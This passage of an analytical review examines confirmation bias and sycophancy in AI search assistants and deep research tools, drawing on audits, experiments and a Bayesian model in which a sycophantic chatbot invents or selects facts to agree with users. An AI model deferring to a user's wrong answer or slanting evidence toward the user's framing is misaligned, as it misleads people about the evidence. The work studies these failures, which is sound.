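The experiment also cannot separate confirmation bias from trust in the user. A person who says "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane" might know something, and the model has no prior knowledge of the invented world to check this against. Giving the guess some weight is reasonable, but the user did not ask the model to skip looking for the alternative. In another version, where the agent stated its own hypothesis before searching, accuracy changed by between −6.0 and +9.5 points, and only GLM-5's gain of 9.5 was statistically reliable. That might suggest that the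 user's authority mattered more than having a hypothesis, but the agents' own hypotheses differed in content and were not always wrong.

### Insistent users and real documents

In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) tested models on difficult questions using a fixed collection of about 100,000 real documents. They recorded a wrong answer that each model gave from memory, then put that answer back into the conversation. In the version with the most pressure, the user claimed to be certain of the answer and asked the model to confirm it.

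In one experiment, the models could not search, and the prompt already contained passages with the right answer. The user's insistence on a wrong answer still lowered accuracy by 32.9 points for Nvidia's Nemotron and by 12.6 points for OpenAI's gpt-oss. Poor searches and unopened documents can't explain these losses. When gpt-oss stopped giving the right answer, it declined to answer more often than it repeated the user's mistake.

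Nemotron lost 16.1 points when the same wrong answer appeared as a confident earlier statement by the assistant, about half the loss seen when the user insisted on it. The wording differed as well as the speaker, so this does not prove that the model gives more weight to the user's statements than to its own. The model had also produced this wrong answer unprompted, so it may have adopted it more readily than it would a user's own misconception.

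Pagadala and colleagues let two of the models search, and sometimes placed the page with the answer at the top of the first set of results. The models often did not open it. Putting the decisive passage in the prompt worked much better. Compared with an uninformative passage, it raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points for Nemotron. Even then, Nemotron used up its searches and returned no answer in 19 of 51 runs.

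When the conversation included a wrong guess, showing agents 20 results per search instead of five increased the share of documents containing the answer that they found by 8.6 percentage points. This did not clearly improve accuracy, which rose by an estimated 0.5 points, with the data compatible with anything from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 6.

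## Audits of AI search products

An auditor of a commercial search product can type a question and record the answer and its links but, unlike a laboratory researcher, usually can't see which searches the product ran or which pages it dropped. In a 2018 blog post, Google gave an early account of a framing effect in its featured snippets, the boxed extracts from web pages that it shows above the ordinary results. Searches for "are reptiles good pets" and "are reptiles bad pets" produced snippets that contradicted each other.

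Google said its systems sometimes favoured pages "strongly aligned with what was asked". It considered this a fault because both searchers want to know how reptiles rate as pets and should get the same snippet. A snippet usually quotes a single page, so even a slight preference for pages that agree with the query can determine the whole answer. Google was exploring solutions, including showing several snippets at once. The same post cites an outside test that found snippets and related formats 97.4% accurate. Both reptile snippets might have passed that test, since each came from a page that answered the question as worded.

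### Debate questions in AI search engines

AI search engines draw on several pages, so they have more chances to include both sides. In *Search Engines in an AI Era*, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2024) asked 21 people to try Perplexity, Bing Copilot and YouChat with debate questions and questions from their own fields. Nineteen complained that the engines tended to take the side a debate question implied.

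One participant said an answer seemed to "conform to my question" although its sources covered both positives and negatives. Another opened a source that gave pros and cons and found the engine had used only the arguments that suited the question. In these cases the engine introduced the slant after retrieval, when it selected passages or wrote the answer. These are participants' impressions of particular answers, so they don't show how often this happens.

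Participants also clicked on fewer sources when a question matched their own view, averaging 0.48, compared with 1.72 when it went against their view. The statistical tests treat each answer as independent, although the same few people supplied all of them, so the difference is less certain than the tiny *p*-values indicate.

The researchers then ran 303 questions through the three engines automatically, using the products as they stood in August 2024. Of these, 168 were debate questions, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" A language model split each answer into statements and sorted them into those that agreed with the question's slant, those that disagreed and those that were neutral. The researchers defined two faults:

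- An answer is **one-sided** unless it contains at least one statement that agrees and at least one that disagrees.
- An answer is **overconfident** if it is one-sided and its language also scores 5 out of 5 for confidence.

The first definition is lenient, because a single dissenting sentence among twenty makes an answer two-sided. Even so, the engines gave one-sided answers to 50% to 80% of the debate questions. Perplexity did so most often, although its answers were the longest, at about 19 statements each, so lack of space was not the reason.

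However, the definition does not record which side an answer took. An answer also counts as one-sided if all its statements disagree with the question's premise, or if all of them are neutral. The researchers also did not ask neutral versions of the same questions, so their rates show how often an answer left out one side, but not how much of this was due to the wording.

### Deep research tools

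Deep research tools run many searches and write a long report, so they might be expected to turn up opposing evidence. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested five of these tools, and GPT-5 with ordinary web search, on the same set of questions. The results date from August 2025. The last column of the table is the average number of statements in an answer multiplied by the share that addressed the question.

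| Product | One-sided answers | Overconfident answers | Relevant statements per answer (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 54.7% | 15.2% | 124 |
| YouChat, deep research | 63.1% | 19.6% | 24 |
| Perplexity, deep research | 63.1% | 5.6% | 7 |
| GPT-5, web search | 69.7% | 16.4% | 14 |
| Gemini, deep research | 80.1% | 11.2% | 3 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0.0% | 5 |

Copilot had the highest rate of one-sided answers but gave no overconfident ones, so cautious language does not mean that an answer covers both sides.

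The ranking partly reflects the length of each product's answers. Suppose one relevant statement in ten disagrees with the question, whatever the product. An answer with five relevant statements would then have about a 59% chance of containing no disagreement, while an answer with 24 would have about an 8% chance. GPT-5's deep research mode was less one-sided than its web search, but its answers also contained about nine times as many relevant statements.

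GPT-5's 54.7% is more surprising given the length of its reports, since the judging model found only one side in more than half of them. Either the reports were extremely lopsided or the judge missed some concessions. Venkit and colleagues compared the judge with human annotators on confidence (a correlation of 0.72) and on whether sources supported statements (0.62), but they report no such check on how it sorted statements into sides.

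Some of the other figures also look doubtful. GPT-5's deep research mode scores exactly 87.5% on three different measures. Two figures for Perplexity's deep research mode are hard to reconcile: 97.5% of its relevant statements had no support in any listed source, yet 58% of its citations were accurate. The general finding that many answers omit a side is more reliable than the ranking of the products.

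DeepTRACE's averages for the length of Perplexity's answers and the number of sources in Bing's match those of the 2024 study to the decimal. Venkit and colleagues therefore probably reused the earlier answers instead of measuring the older AI search engines a second time.

The clearest evidence of framing in DeepTRACE comes from a pair of questions about bottled water. When asked "why should we ban bottled water?", GPT-5's deep research mode wrote a report that mostly argued for a ban. When asked "why should we not ban bottled water?", it cited evidence that bottled water has the smallest environmental footprint of any packaged drink, and that a ban at one university had increased plastic waste by 8.5% because students bought other drinks. The second report mentioned the environmental argument for a ban, but mainly to rebut it.

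Venkit and colleagues call this sycophantic, meaning that the system favours agreement with the user. But a "why should we" question is a request for reasons on one side, which a student preparing for a debate might want. An undecided person could type the same words, and the question alone isn't enough to distinguish the two users.

### Safe and unsafe versions of a health question

A larger test with matched questions found little sign of such agreement in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) used three versions of each of 157 yes-or-no questions about pregnancy and baby care, such as "Can infants have juice?", "Is it safe for infants to have juice?" and "Is it unsafe for infants to have juice?" They ran all the versions in April 2025, and for 118 questions all three produced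 an Overview. Human coders then labelled each of the 354 answers as mainly about benefits, mainly about harms, or neutral.

The slant of the question was not significantly associated with the slant of the answer (*p* = 0.08). The test statistic corresponds to a weak association, about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. If most of these questions had shown the same pattern as the one about reptiles, the association would have been much stronger.

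Hu and colleagues reasonably conclude that they found no evidence of confirmation bias, but their test could have missed a small effect. It treated the 354 answers as independent, although they came in sets of three on the same subject. Much of the variation in the answers presumably depends on whether the subject is harmless or dangerous. Comparing answers within each set would have removed that variation and made any effect of wording easier to detect.

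The results also depend on which Overviews Google chose to display. In the full audit of 1,508 queries, Hu and colleagues found 157 Overviews in the page's code that were hidden from users. These were less relevant than the visible ones and often contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material. Google may therefore remove some slanted answers after generating them.

Hu and colleagues argue that earlier audits found confirmation bias because they did not control for a question's topic and type. This is a reasonable criticism of the overall rates, but it doesn't explain the bottled water reports, which shared a topic and question type. A more likely explanation is that "is it safe?" is a request to check something, while "why should we?" is a request for arguments. Doctors also agree about many risks in pregnancy, so both versions of a question can lead to the same advice. Yun and colleagues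 similarly found only a small effect when they asked opposite questions about the same medical trials.

The audit can't show whether Google solved its problem with featured snippets, because only eight sets of questions produced a snippet for all three versions. On 322 pages that displayed both a snippet and an Overview, the two were inconsistent in about a third of cases. Most of these inconsistencies were differences in numbers, conditions or levels of risk, and the two directly contradicted each other in only 1.8% of all cases.

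### Whether an AI Overview appears

Phrasing has a much clearer association with whether Google shows an AI Overview. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, entered 55,393 trending queries into Google between March 13 and April 21, 2026. Overviews appeared for 64.7% of queries that began with a question word such as "how" or "is", compared with 9.5% of the others.

| Type of query | Share with an AI Overview |
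|---|---|
| Begins with "how" | 84.3% |
| Begins with "why" | 73.4% |
| Begins with "is" | 55.5% |
| Begins with "did" | 39.8% |
| Two words, not a question | 3.4% |
| Six or more words, not a question | 38.7% |

The researchers did not compare different wordings of the same query, so subject matter may explain some of these differences. About half of the queries were about sport, and many people searching for a team's name want a score rather than an explanation. The pattern still matters for leading queries, because someone who types "why is nuclear energy dangerous" is more likely to get a single written answer than someone who types "nuclear energy".

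Overviews were less common on contested subjects, appearing for 7.5% of queries about politics and 9.6% of those about law and government, compared with 13.7% overall. Xu and colleagues see this as consistent with Google's stated caution about sensitive topics, although the rate for health was 26.6%. These rates depend heavily on the sample. In Hu and colleagues' audit, where most queries were full questions about pregnancy or baby care, visible Overviews appeared 84% of the time.

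Xu and colleagues split the Overviews into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages supported 89.0% of them. The pages did not address 7.0% of the claims and contained contradictory or conflicting evidence on the remaining 4.1%. The cited websites had higher average credibility scores than the ordinary results on the same results page (0.732 compared with 0.611 on a scale from 0 to 1). The study did not measure the stance of the answers.

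Nearly 30% of the websites cited in Overviews did not appear on the first page of ordinary results, so an auditor can't use the links below an Overview to determine the mix of stances in its sources.

### What summaries keep from their sources

*Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared AI answers with the sources they cited, using 11,000 real Google queries, 1,000 on each of 11 topics such as music, sport and religion. The study did not pair queries with opposed versions, so it can show what a product selects when it summarises, but not whether a leading query changes that selection. It mainly compared GPT-4o-mini without web search, the same model with search, Google's AI Overviews and ordinary Google results.

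Tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up about 2.5% of the words in GPT-4o-mini's answers without search, 1.5% in its answers with search, and 1.0% in Google's Overviews. Only the comparison between the two GPT-4o-mini figures isolates the effect of search, because Google's Overviews come from a different model.

Answers with search averaged 140 words, compared with 87 without it. Multiplying average length by the average rate of tentative words gives about two per answer in both cases, so the 40% drop in that rate seems to come from added unhedged text rather than fewer hedges. Google's Overviews averaged 83 words and, by the same calculation, less than one tentative word.

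In Huang and colleagues' word counts, words expressing certainty fell from about 1.0% without search to 0.7% with it and 0.5% in Google's Overviews, although they report that search preserved the language of confidence. Hedges declined somewhat faster than expressions of certainty.

The findings about sources are more relevant to slant. Summaries drew disproportionately on Wikipedia and longer sources, and made less use of social media and sources with a negative tone, even when they cited those sources. A reader who sees a critical page among the links could therefore overestimate how much the answer drew on it.

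Pages with a negative tone can agree with the user, as they often do for the query "caffeine health risks". If summaries also played down pages with a negative tone on contested questions, Ruth and Karl would both get answers more favourable to nuclear energy than the sources warranted. This would be a bias in the system rather than agreement with the user.

The products also drew on different parts of the web. Only about 40 of the 100 websites that GPT-4o-mini cited most often were also among the top 100 in Google's ordinary results. Social media supplied 0.1% of the model's citations, compared with 8.5% for AI Overviews and 13.4% for ordinary results. People who type the same words into different products can therefore receive different evidence, which is why Huang and colleagues use the term "answer bubbles".

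### Questions built on false stories

Some leading questions rest on a false claim. In August 2026, NPR's *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* reported a test of 30 such questions, which NPR developed with NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods. The questions repeated recent false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. One asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Every chatbot and Google's AI Overview corrected the false premise of that question.

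On average, chatbots debunked the false narratives about three-quarters of the time, and they left narratives unchallenged less often than search engines did. AI summaries on search pages also debunked most of the narratives, but they left narratives unchallenged more often than the search engines' ordinary links did. Google's summaries did best, followed by DuckDuckGo's and then Microsoft Bing's.

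NPR counted a search engine as passing if even one relevant link on its first page was accurate, whether or not a user would have opened it. Chatbots and summaries had to challenge the story in the answer itself. Chatbots did better than search engines despite this stricter test, which may also explain part of the summaries' worse result.

In most cases, AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as search engines linked to them. The chatbots' advantage therefore probably came more from how they handled such sources than from avoiding them. For example, when asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT noted that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media.

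Google told NPR that the test queries were rare and that many of the "failed" answers still gave useful context and links. The test was also so small that each question accounts for more than three percentage points of a product's score. Bing showed summaries for fewer than half of the queries, so its result is based on even fewer answers.

These results are evidence against the idea that AI assistants repeat whatever a question assumes. But rejecting a false premise is usually easier than balancing a contested question, because the system doesn't have to weigh opposing cases. One reliable report that Russia shelled the monastery is enough to correct the question, and a search for the false claim can often find such a report.

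The question "Why should we ban bottled water?" contains no such error, because reasons for a ban exist. An answer can list them accurately without mentioning the reasons against one. To give a balanced answer, the system has to recognise that the question is contested, search for arguments the user did not ask for, and decide how much space they deserve, and no single document explains how to do this.

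A product could therefore do very well in NPR's test and badly in DeepTRACE. For example, an answer that only refutes a false story would pass NPR's test but count as one-sided under DeepTRACE's definition, because it contains no statement on the question's side.

### A product's own political lean

An answer can also take a side because the model favours that side regardless of who is asking. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, tested this for *The Washington Post* in June by putting political questions to six models with personalisation turned off. A reporter recorded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The table combines Schaul's results with model versions and percentages from The Decoder, a technology news site, and Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*.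 The last two figures for GPT-5.5 are estimates based on its single right-leaning answer and on percentages that fit a set of 30 questions.

| Model | Only left-leaning arguments | Only right-leaning arguments | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | about 3% | about 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Gab Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
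| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% |

The instructions limited answers to 30 words, which left little room for a second argument. Anthropic objected that this does not reflect how most people use Claude, and OpenAI said it could not reproduce the findings. The limit can't explain the whole pattern, since Gemini usually fit both sides within it and most models' one-sided answers leaned left. Schaul also tested the models through an API and mentions no web search, so the results provide little evidence about retrieval.

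Asking each question in two opposite wordings would separate a product's own lean from agreement with the user. Suppose auditors score answers from −1 (strongly against a proposal) to +1 (strongly in favour). If *a* is the score when the question favours the proposal and *b* is the score when the question opposes it, then:

- own lean = (*a* + *b*) ÷ 2
- agreement with the user = (*a* − *b*) ÷ 2

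A product that scores +0.8 and +0.4 leans in favour by 0.6 and shifts towards each user by 0.2. One that scores +0.6 and −0.6 has no lean but shifts towards each user by 0.6.

Gemini gave both sides in 93% of its answers in the *Post*'s test, but DeepTRACE rated 80.1% of Gemini's deep research answers to debate questions as one-sided. One would expect this contrast from a product that is balanced by default but follows leading questions. However, the two tests also differed in the version of Gemini, the questions and the scoring methods, so the contrast is only suggestive.

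Users may not want such behaviour. In the earlier academic study that supplied the *Post*'s questions, 10,000 Americans rated AI answers for political slant. They preferred neutral answers even over answers that matched their own party's views.

### The variety of claims across 27 systems

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) measured variety instead of balance. The study sampled answers from 27 language models, using many differently worded prompts on each topic, and compared the range of claims with that in web search results. It covered 155 topics, including nuclear weapons and the Falklands War, according to ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Give You a Smaller Slice of Knowledge Than Google* (2026). The most varied model scored 2,621 on a diversity scale adapted from ecology, while web search scored 3,110.

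ScholarPeer describes this as a gap of 18.7%, which is how much higher web search scored than the model. Relative to web search, the model's score was 15.7% lower. Other models had larger gaps, although newer models tended to produce more varied claims than older ones.

*What and Whose Knowledge?* also found that RAG significantly increased the variety of claims and that larger models produced less variety than smaller ones. Retrieval can therefore make an assistant's answers more varied overall, even though a leading query can narrow the evidence behind any one answer.

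The study pools answers to many prompts, so a high diversity score doesn't mean each user sees a wide range of claims. Suppose an assistant gave only the case for a ban to users who asked "why should we ban bottled water?" and only the case against to users who asked the opposite question. Its pooled answers would contain as many different claims as those of an assistant that gave everyone both cases, but each user would see only one case.

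## What one-sided but true evidence does to belief

A user who sees only the case for banning bottled water still has to decide how far to believe it. Probability theory provides a standard for how much a piece of evidence should change a belief, and shows how that amount depends on how the evidence was chosen.

### Updating by odds

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a belief of 60% means odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. To update, a reader multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. This is Bayes' rule, and someone who follows it exactly is a Bayesian. A document that is twice as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false doubles the odds, and one that is half as likely halves them.

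Suppose Ruth thinks it 60% likely that a proposed nuclear plant would lower electricity bills, and Karl thinks it 40% likely. Each types a leading query and gets four documents that agree with it and one that opposes it. Ruth's odds double four times and halve once:

1.5 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 ÷ 2 = 12

Odds of 12 mean a probability of 12/13, or about 92%. Karl's odds fall from 2/3 to 1/12, a probability of about 8%. The two began 20 percentage points apart and end about 85 points apart. Yet both reasoned correctly from what they took to be a fair sample, and every document may be accurate. The average of their two probabilities is 50% before and after.

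With three documents on each side, the doublings and halvings cancel, and Ruth and Karl stay at 60% and 40%. The same would happen if they swapped links, since their ten documents, if all different, include five on each side.

The size of the effect depends on how strong and how independent the documents are. If each one changed the odds by a factor of 1.2 instead of 2, Ruth would end at 72% and Karl at 28%. If Ruth's four agreeing articles all rewrote the same press release, she would have only one piece of evidence for the claim and one against, and should stay at 60%. The example shows only what could happen. In Leung and Urminsky's caffeine study, people's own searches brought their beliefs closer together on average.

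### Discounting for selection

Ruth's mistake was to treat her results as a fair sample. She observed that her query returned four agreeing documents and one opposing document, so she should ask how probable that result would be if the claim were true and if it were false. If the query is equally likely to return that mix either way, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the count is not evidence either way. If it would return that mix 90% of the time when the claim is true and 60% of the time when it is false, the ratio is 1.5.

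| How the query selected the documents | Likelihood ratio for the whole set | Ruth, from 60% | Karl, from 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair sample | 8 | 92% | 8% |
| Selection favoured the query's side | 1.5 | 69% | 31% |
| Same mix whether the claim is true or false | 1 | 60% | 40% |

The same five documents can therefore justify three different beliefs, and Ruth can't tell which one is right by checking the citations. Discounting the four-to-one mix can also be a mistake, because it would be real evidence for her side if the assistant had broadened her query before searching.

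The discount applies to the number of documents on each side. An argument Ruth can check herself, such as a cost calculation, is just as strong no matter how it reached her, although she hasn't seen the replies to it.

Economists have studied a harder case, in which whoever selects the evidence wants a particular outcome. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed a salesman who earns more when the buyer buys more. The salesman has several facts about a product and can report or conceal any of them, but cannot misreport them. Milgrom proved that if the buyer can tell when something is missing, the salesman ends up disclosing everything that matters to the purchase, including unfavourable facts.

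Because the salesman can always tell the whole truth, he never chooses a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate of quality than the whole truth would. The buyer's estimates are therefore never too low. If the buyer understands the salesman's strategy, they are also right on average, so they can't ever be too high. Concealment gains the salesman nothing, because the buyer in effect assumes the worst about anything he withholds.

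Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only *k* facts out of *N*, which is closer to reading a short AI answer. The salesman then reports the *k* most favourable facts, and the buyer concludes that none of the others is better than the weakest one reported. How much the buyer learns depends on *N*. A buyer learns a lot about a product from the best five facts out of six, but very little from the best five out of 5,000.

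Unlike the salesman, a retriever favours whichever side the user typed. It also does not provide fuller information in response to scepticism, as the salesman does for Milgrom's buyer, so Ruth's scepticism changes only her own belief.

She may also be unable to tell that anything is missing. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose product tests are sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces good results and stays silent about bad ones. The buyer cannot distinguish that silence from an inconclusive test, so some information always remains hidden. Similarly, an answer with no opposing pages could mean that none exist, that the search missed them, or that the assistant dropped them.

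To correct her belief properly, Ruth would need to know which searches the assistant ran, whether the documents drew on separate evidence, and how often the searches would return such a mix if the claim were false. That frequency depends on how much material exists on each side. Even professional auditors usually can't see the searches.

People also tend to correct too little for evidence they know is one-sided. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, asked students to predict how many of 20 jurors who had read both sides' arguments in a legal case had sided with the plaintiff. Some students read only one side's arguments, with repeated reminders of this in the instructions. On average, they predicted 12.3 votes after reading the plaintiff's arguments and 9.5 after reading the defendant's, compared with 11.3 among students who read both. Students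 who read one side also gave narrower ranges for their predictions, so they were more confident even though they had less information.

In a later experiment, some students first rated how strong the other side's arguments were likely to be. This reduced the gap between the two sets of predictions from 7.1 votes to 2.7, a larger reduction than Leung and Urminsky got by asking people to consider the opposite query. But Brenner and colleagues had designed the missing arguments to be easy to guess from the background facts, and someone researching an unfamiliar subject may be unable to guess them.

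### A model of an agreeable chatbot

In a conversation, the selection of evidence can follow the user's belief as it changes. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models this to study how extended chatbot conversations can leave people confident in outlandish beliefs. Many commentators blame sycophancy, and the paper examines whether sycophancy could mislead even a Bayesian.

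Their simulated user considers a claim that is in fact true, such as "vaccines are safe", and starts at 50%. Each round has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she has a 70% chance of saying so.
2. The bot privately draws two facts. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the truth and a 40% chance of supporting the falsehood.
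3. The bot reports one fact.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

With probability π, the bot is sycophantic in step 3 and gives whichever report best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully. The user assumes that every report is randomly chosen and truthful, so each one multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5.

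Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds for each of 11 values of π, from 0 to 1. They counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood, which takes 12 more reports for the falsehood than for the truth. This almost never happened with an honest bot (π = 0), and the settings imply a rate below 1%. It happened half the time with a bot that was always sycophantic (π = 1), because the bot reinforced whichever opinion the user happened to voice first. Even at π = 0.1, the rate was significantly higher than with an honest bot. A bot that invented facts at random misled fewer users than one that invented agreeable facts, so agreement added to the harm done by the falsehoods.

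### When the bot can only tell the truth

In the second version, the bot can't invent anything and can only choose which of its two facts to report. Chandra and colleagues compare this bot to a chatbot that uses RAG and cites its sources, but whose training still rewards user approval. The user reached false certainty less often than in the first version, but the rate still rose with π and was significantly higher than the honest bot's at π = 0.1 and above.

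True facts can have this effect in the model. If the user voices the false opinion, a sycophantic bot can support it 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), failing only when both facts favour the truth. If she voices the true opinion, the bot can support it 84% of the time (1 − 0.4²). At the start, when she is equally likely to voice either, 40% of the reports favour the falsehood, exactly as with an honest bot. But if chance raises her belief in the falsehood above about 71%, more than half of the reports will favour it, and her belief in it will tend to keep rising.

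With these numbers, a user whose bot is always sycophantic but always truthful has about a 15% chance of becoming 99% sure of the falsehood. In most of the other conversations, the evidence eventually leads her to the truth.

### When the user knows about the bias

In the third version, the user knows that the bot may be sycophantic. She starts by treating every value of π as equally likely, then estimates π along with the truth of the claim. On average she learned how sycophantic the bot was, and if it was very sycophantic, she stopped trusting it and her belief in the claim stayed near 50%. When the bot could invent facts, false certainty was much rarer than for the naive user, but still significantly more common than with an honest bot for π between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher values, she detected the sycophancy quickly.

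Chandra and colleagues also paired the informed user with the truthful bot. Informed users again reached false certainty less often than naive users, but their rate rose with π and was significantly higher than with the honest bot from π = 0.2 upward. The truthful bot misled informed users more often than the inventing bot did. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selecting true facts leaves fewer statistical traces than inventing them does.

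These effects on informed users must be small, however. If a Bayesian starts at even odds and correctly understands how a source might behave, she can reach odds of 99 to 1 for a falsehood at most once in 99 times, averaged over the kinds of source she thought possible. The informed user meets these conditions, so she cannot become this confident in a falsehood more than about 1% of the time, averaged across all values of π. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that some of the increases are small, but argue that even tiny rates matter when a billion people use chatbots. The large effects in their model occur only when the user is wrong about how the bot selects its facts.

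### How the model compares with assistants that search

In some ways, a search assistant could do more than the bot in this model. The bot has only two facts to choose from. With five, it could find a true one to support the falsehood 92% of the time, and the web offers far more. The bot also draws its facts without regard to what the user said, whereas a leading query can affect which documents the retriever returns before the language model chooses among them. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) adds retrieval to this kind of model by making each reply depend on both the user's current view and evidence from the internet.

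In other ways, the danger is greater in the model than in real search. The model's bot gives one fact per reply, while a search assistant usually gives several, sometimes with a caveat. If the bot reported both of its facts, it could not choose which one to show. The simulated user takes a side in every round, but most real queries are neutral. The simulated user also receives up to 100 independent facts, while many people ask only once and web pages often repeat one another.

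The realistic value of π is also uncertain. Chandra and colleagues cite a measurement of 50% to 70% across leading models. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites the same research for an overall rate of 58.2%, but notes that models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7% of cases. A real assistant's rate probably also depends on the evidence. In Amirshahi and colleagues' health tests, one helpful document removed most of the effect of the user's wording.

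Assistants may not be seeking approval when they defer to users. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found that models still deferred when no approval was at stake. The models also revised their answers in response to outside sources, more so when the information seemed better supported. Shapira and colleagues conclude that models treat a user's assertion as evidence and give it too much weight. The arithmetic still holds under this explanation, because it requires only that the selection follow the user's opinion.

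### Agreeable examples in a guessing game

Batista and Griffiths tested a similar mechanism on people. They first showed mathematically that if a chatbot draws its examples from whatever hypothesis the user states, individual users become more confident, but the average belief across many users does not move towards the truth. Ruth and Karl's average did not move towards the truth either.

They then gave 557 people a version of Wason's number puzzle in which the rule was "three even numbers". Participants saw 2, 4, 6, guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A chatbot based on GPT-5.1 then supplied another sequence, and they guessed again, for three rounds in all. The chatbot's instructions differed between groups.

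| Sequences from the chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Even numbers that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Even numbers that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about which to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Without special instructions, the chatbot produced much the same results as one told to confirm people's guesses.

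The effect on confidence is clearer than the effect on discovery. The difference in discovery between confirming and contradicting sequences could be due to chance (*p* = 0.14). Random sequences did much better than the default chatbot, but Batista and Griffiths had not planned that comparison. A contradicting sequence such as 2, 8, 14 rules out the guess "goes up by two" but still suggests even spacing, which may be why random sequences helped more. The puzzle had low stakes, and participants had no earlier opinions to defend.

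### Accurate summaries with a slant

On political subjects, where people already have opinions, a single slanted but accurate text seems to have a small effect. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read about a 1919 general strike in Seattle and 1968 student protests that led to the creation of ethnic studies departments. They randomly assigned participants to read summaries from Wikipedia or default, liberal or conservative summaries written by GPT-4o. The AI summaries were factually accurate but differed in framing.

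Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored these opinions from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summaries | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.13 |

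All three differences are statistically significant but modest. At a *d* of 0.14, a random reader of the default summaries would be more liberal than a random Wikipedia reader about 54% of the time. Shu and colleagues describe the rise from 3.47 to 3.57 as a shift from a moderate stance towards a somewhat liberal one, which overstates a change of a tenth of a point. The comparison also doesn't show that Wikipedia's version was neutral.

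Liberal summaries moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by about 0.2 points each. Conservative summaries had a reliable effect only on conservatives, who became 0.17 points more conservative. The default summaries had a reliable effect across the whole sample, but not within any of the three groups.

Based on these figures, if an assistant gave each reader a version that matched their politics, liberals and conservatives would end up roughly 0.38 points further apart than if everyone had read Wikipedia. That would be amplification, but it is an extrapolation, because Shu and colleagues assigned the summaries at random, and participants typed no queries and did not rate their opinions beforehand. AlphaGalileo's press release, *AI's hidden bias*, suggests that the effects could compound for people who often ask chatbots for facts, but the experiment measured opinions after only one session.

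### Misleading without meaning to

GPT-4o's default summaries had a liberal slant, though nobody instructed it to give them one. Is an accurate but one-sided answer misleading when nobody intends it to be?

The closest human behaviour is paltering, which *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines as the active use of true statements to create a false impression. In its example, a recruiter with only one suitable candidate tells her that more than 100 people applied and that the ten with the strongest credentials had interviews. Both statements are true, but they suggest that the recruiter has other good options. Rogers and colleagues found that people who palter focus on the truth of their words, while their targets focus on the false impression and, once they discover it, judge paltering about as harshly as lying.

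A one-sided AI answer has the same form as the recruiter's palter, but the recruiter wants the candidate to believe something false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, many philosophers hold that deception must be intentional, and use "mislead" for causing a false belief, intentionally or not. Suppose Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul assumes she means C. S. Lewis. In this usage, she has misled him but not deceived him. An assistant could likewise mislead Ruth without intending to.

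To be misled, Ruth must end up with a false belief. She could be right that the plant would lower bills and still wrongly believe that the evidence is as lopsided as her five documents suggest. If she knows she is reading one side's case, even a very one-sided answer need not mislead her.

The philosopher Jennifer Saul argues in *Just go ahead and lie* (2012) that deliberately misleading someone is no better than lying, all else being equal. She notes in *Lying, Misleading, and What is Said* that many people find it natural to think misleading is better. Her argument challenges the idea that a developer can excuse a misleading answer by pointing out that every sentence is true. It concerns deliberate acts, so it does not show that an accidental slant is as bad as a lie. But a developer who knows that a product regularly gives people a false picture of the evidence, and leaves it unchanged,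 has a weaker claim to innocence than Steffi.

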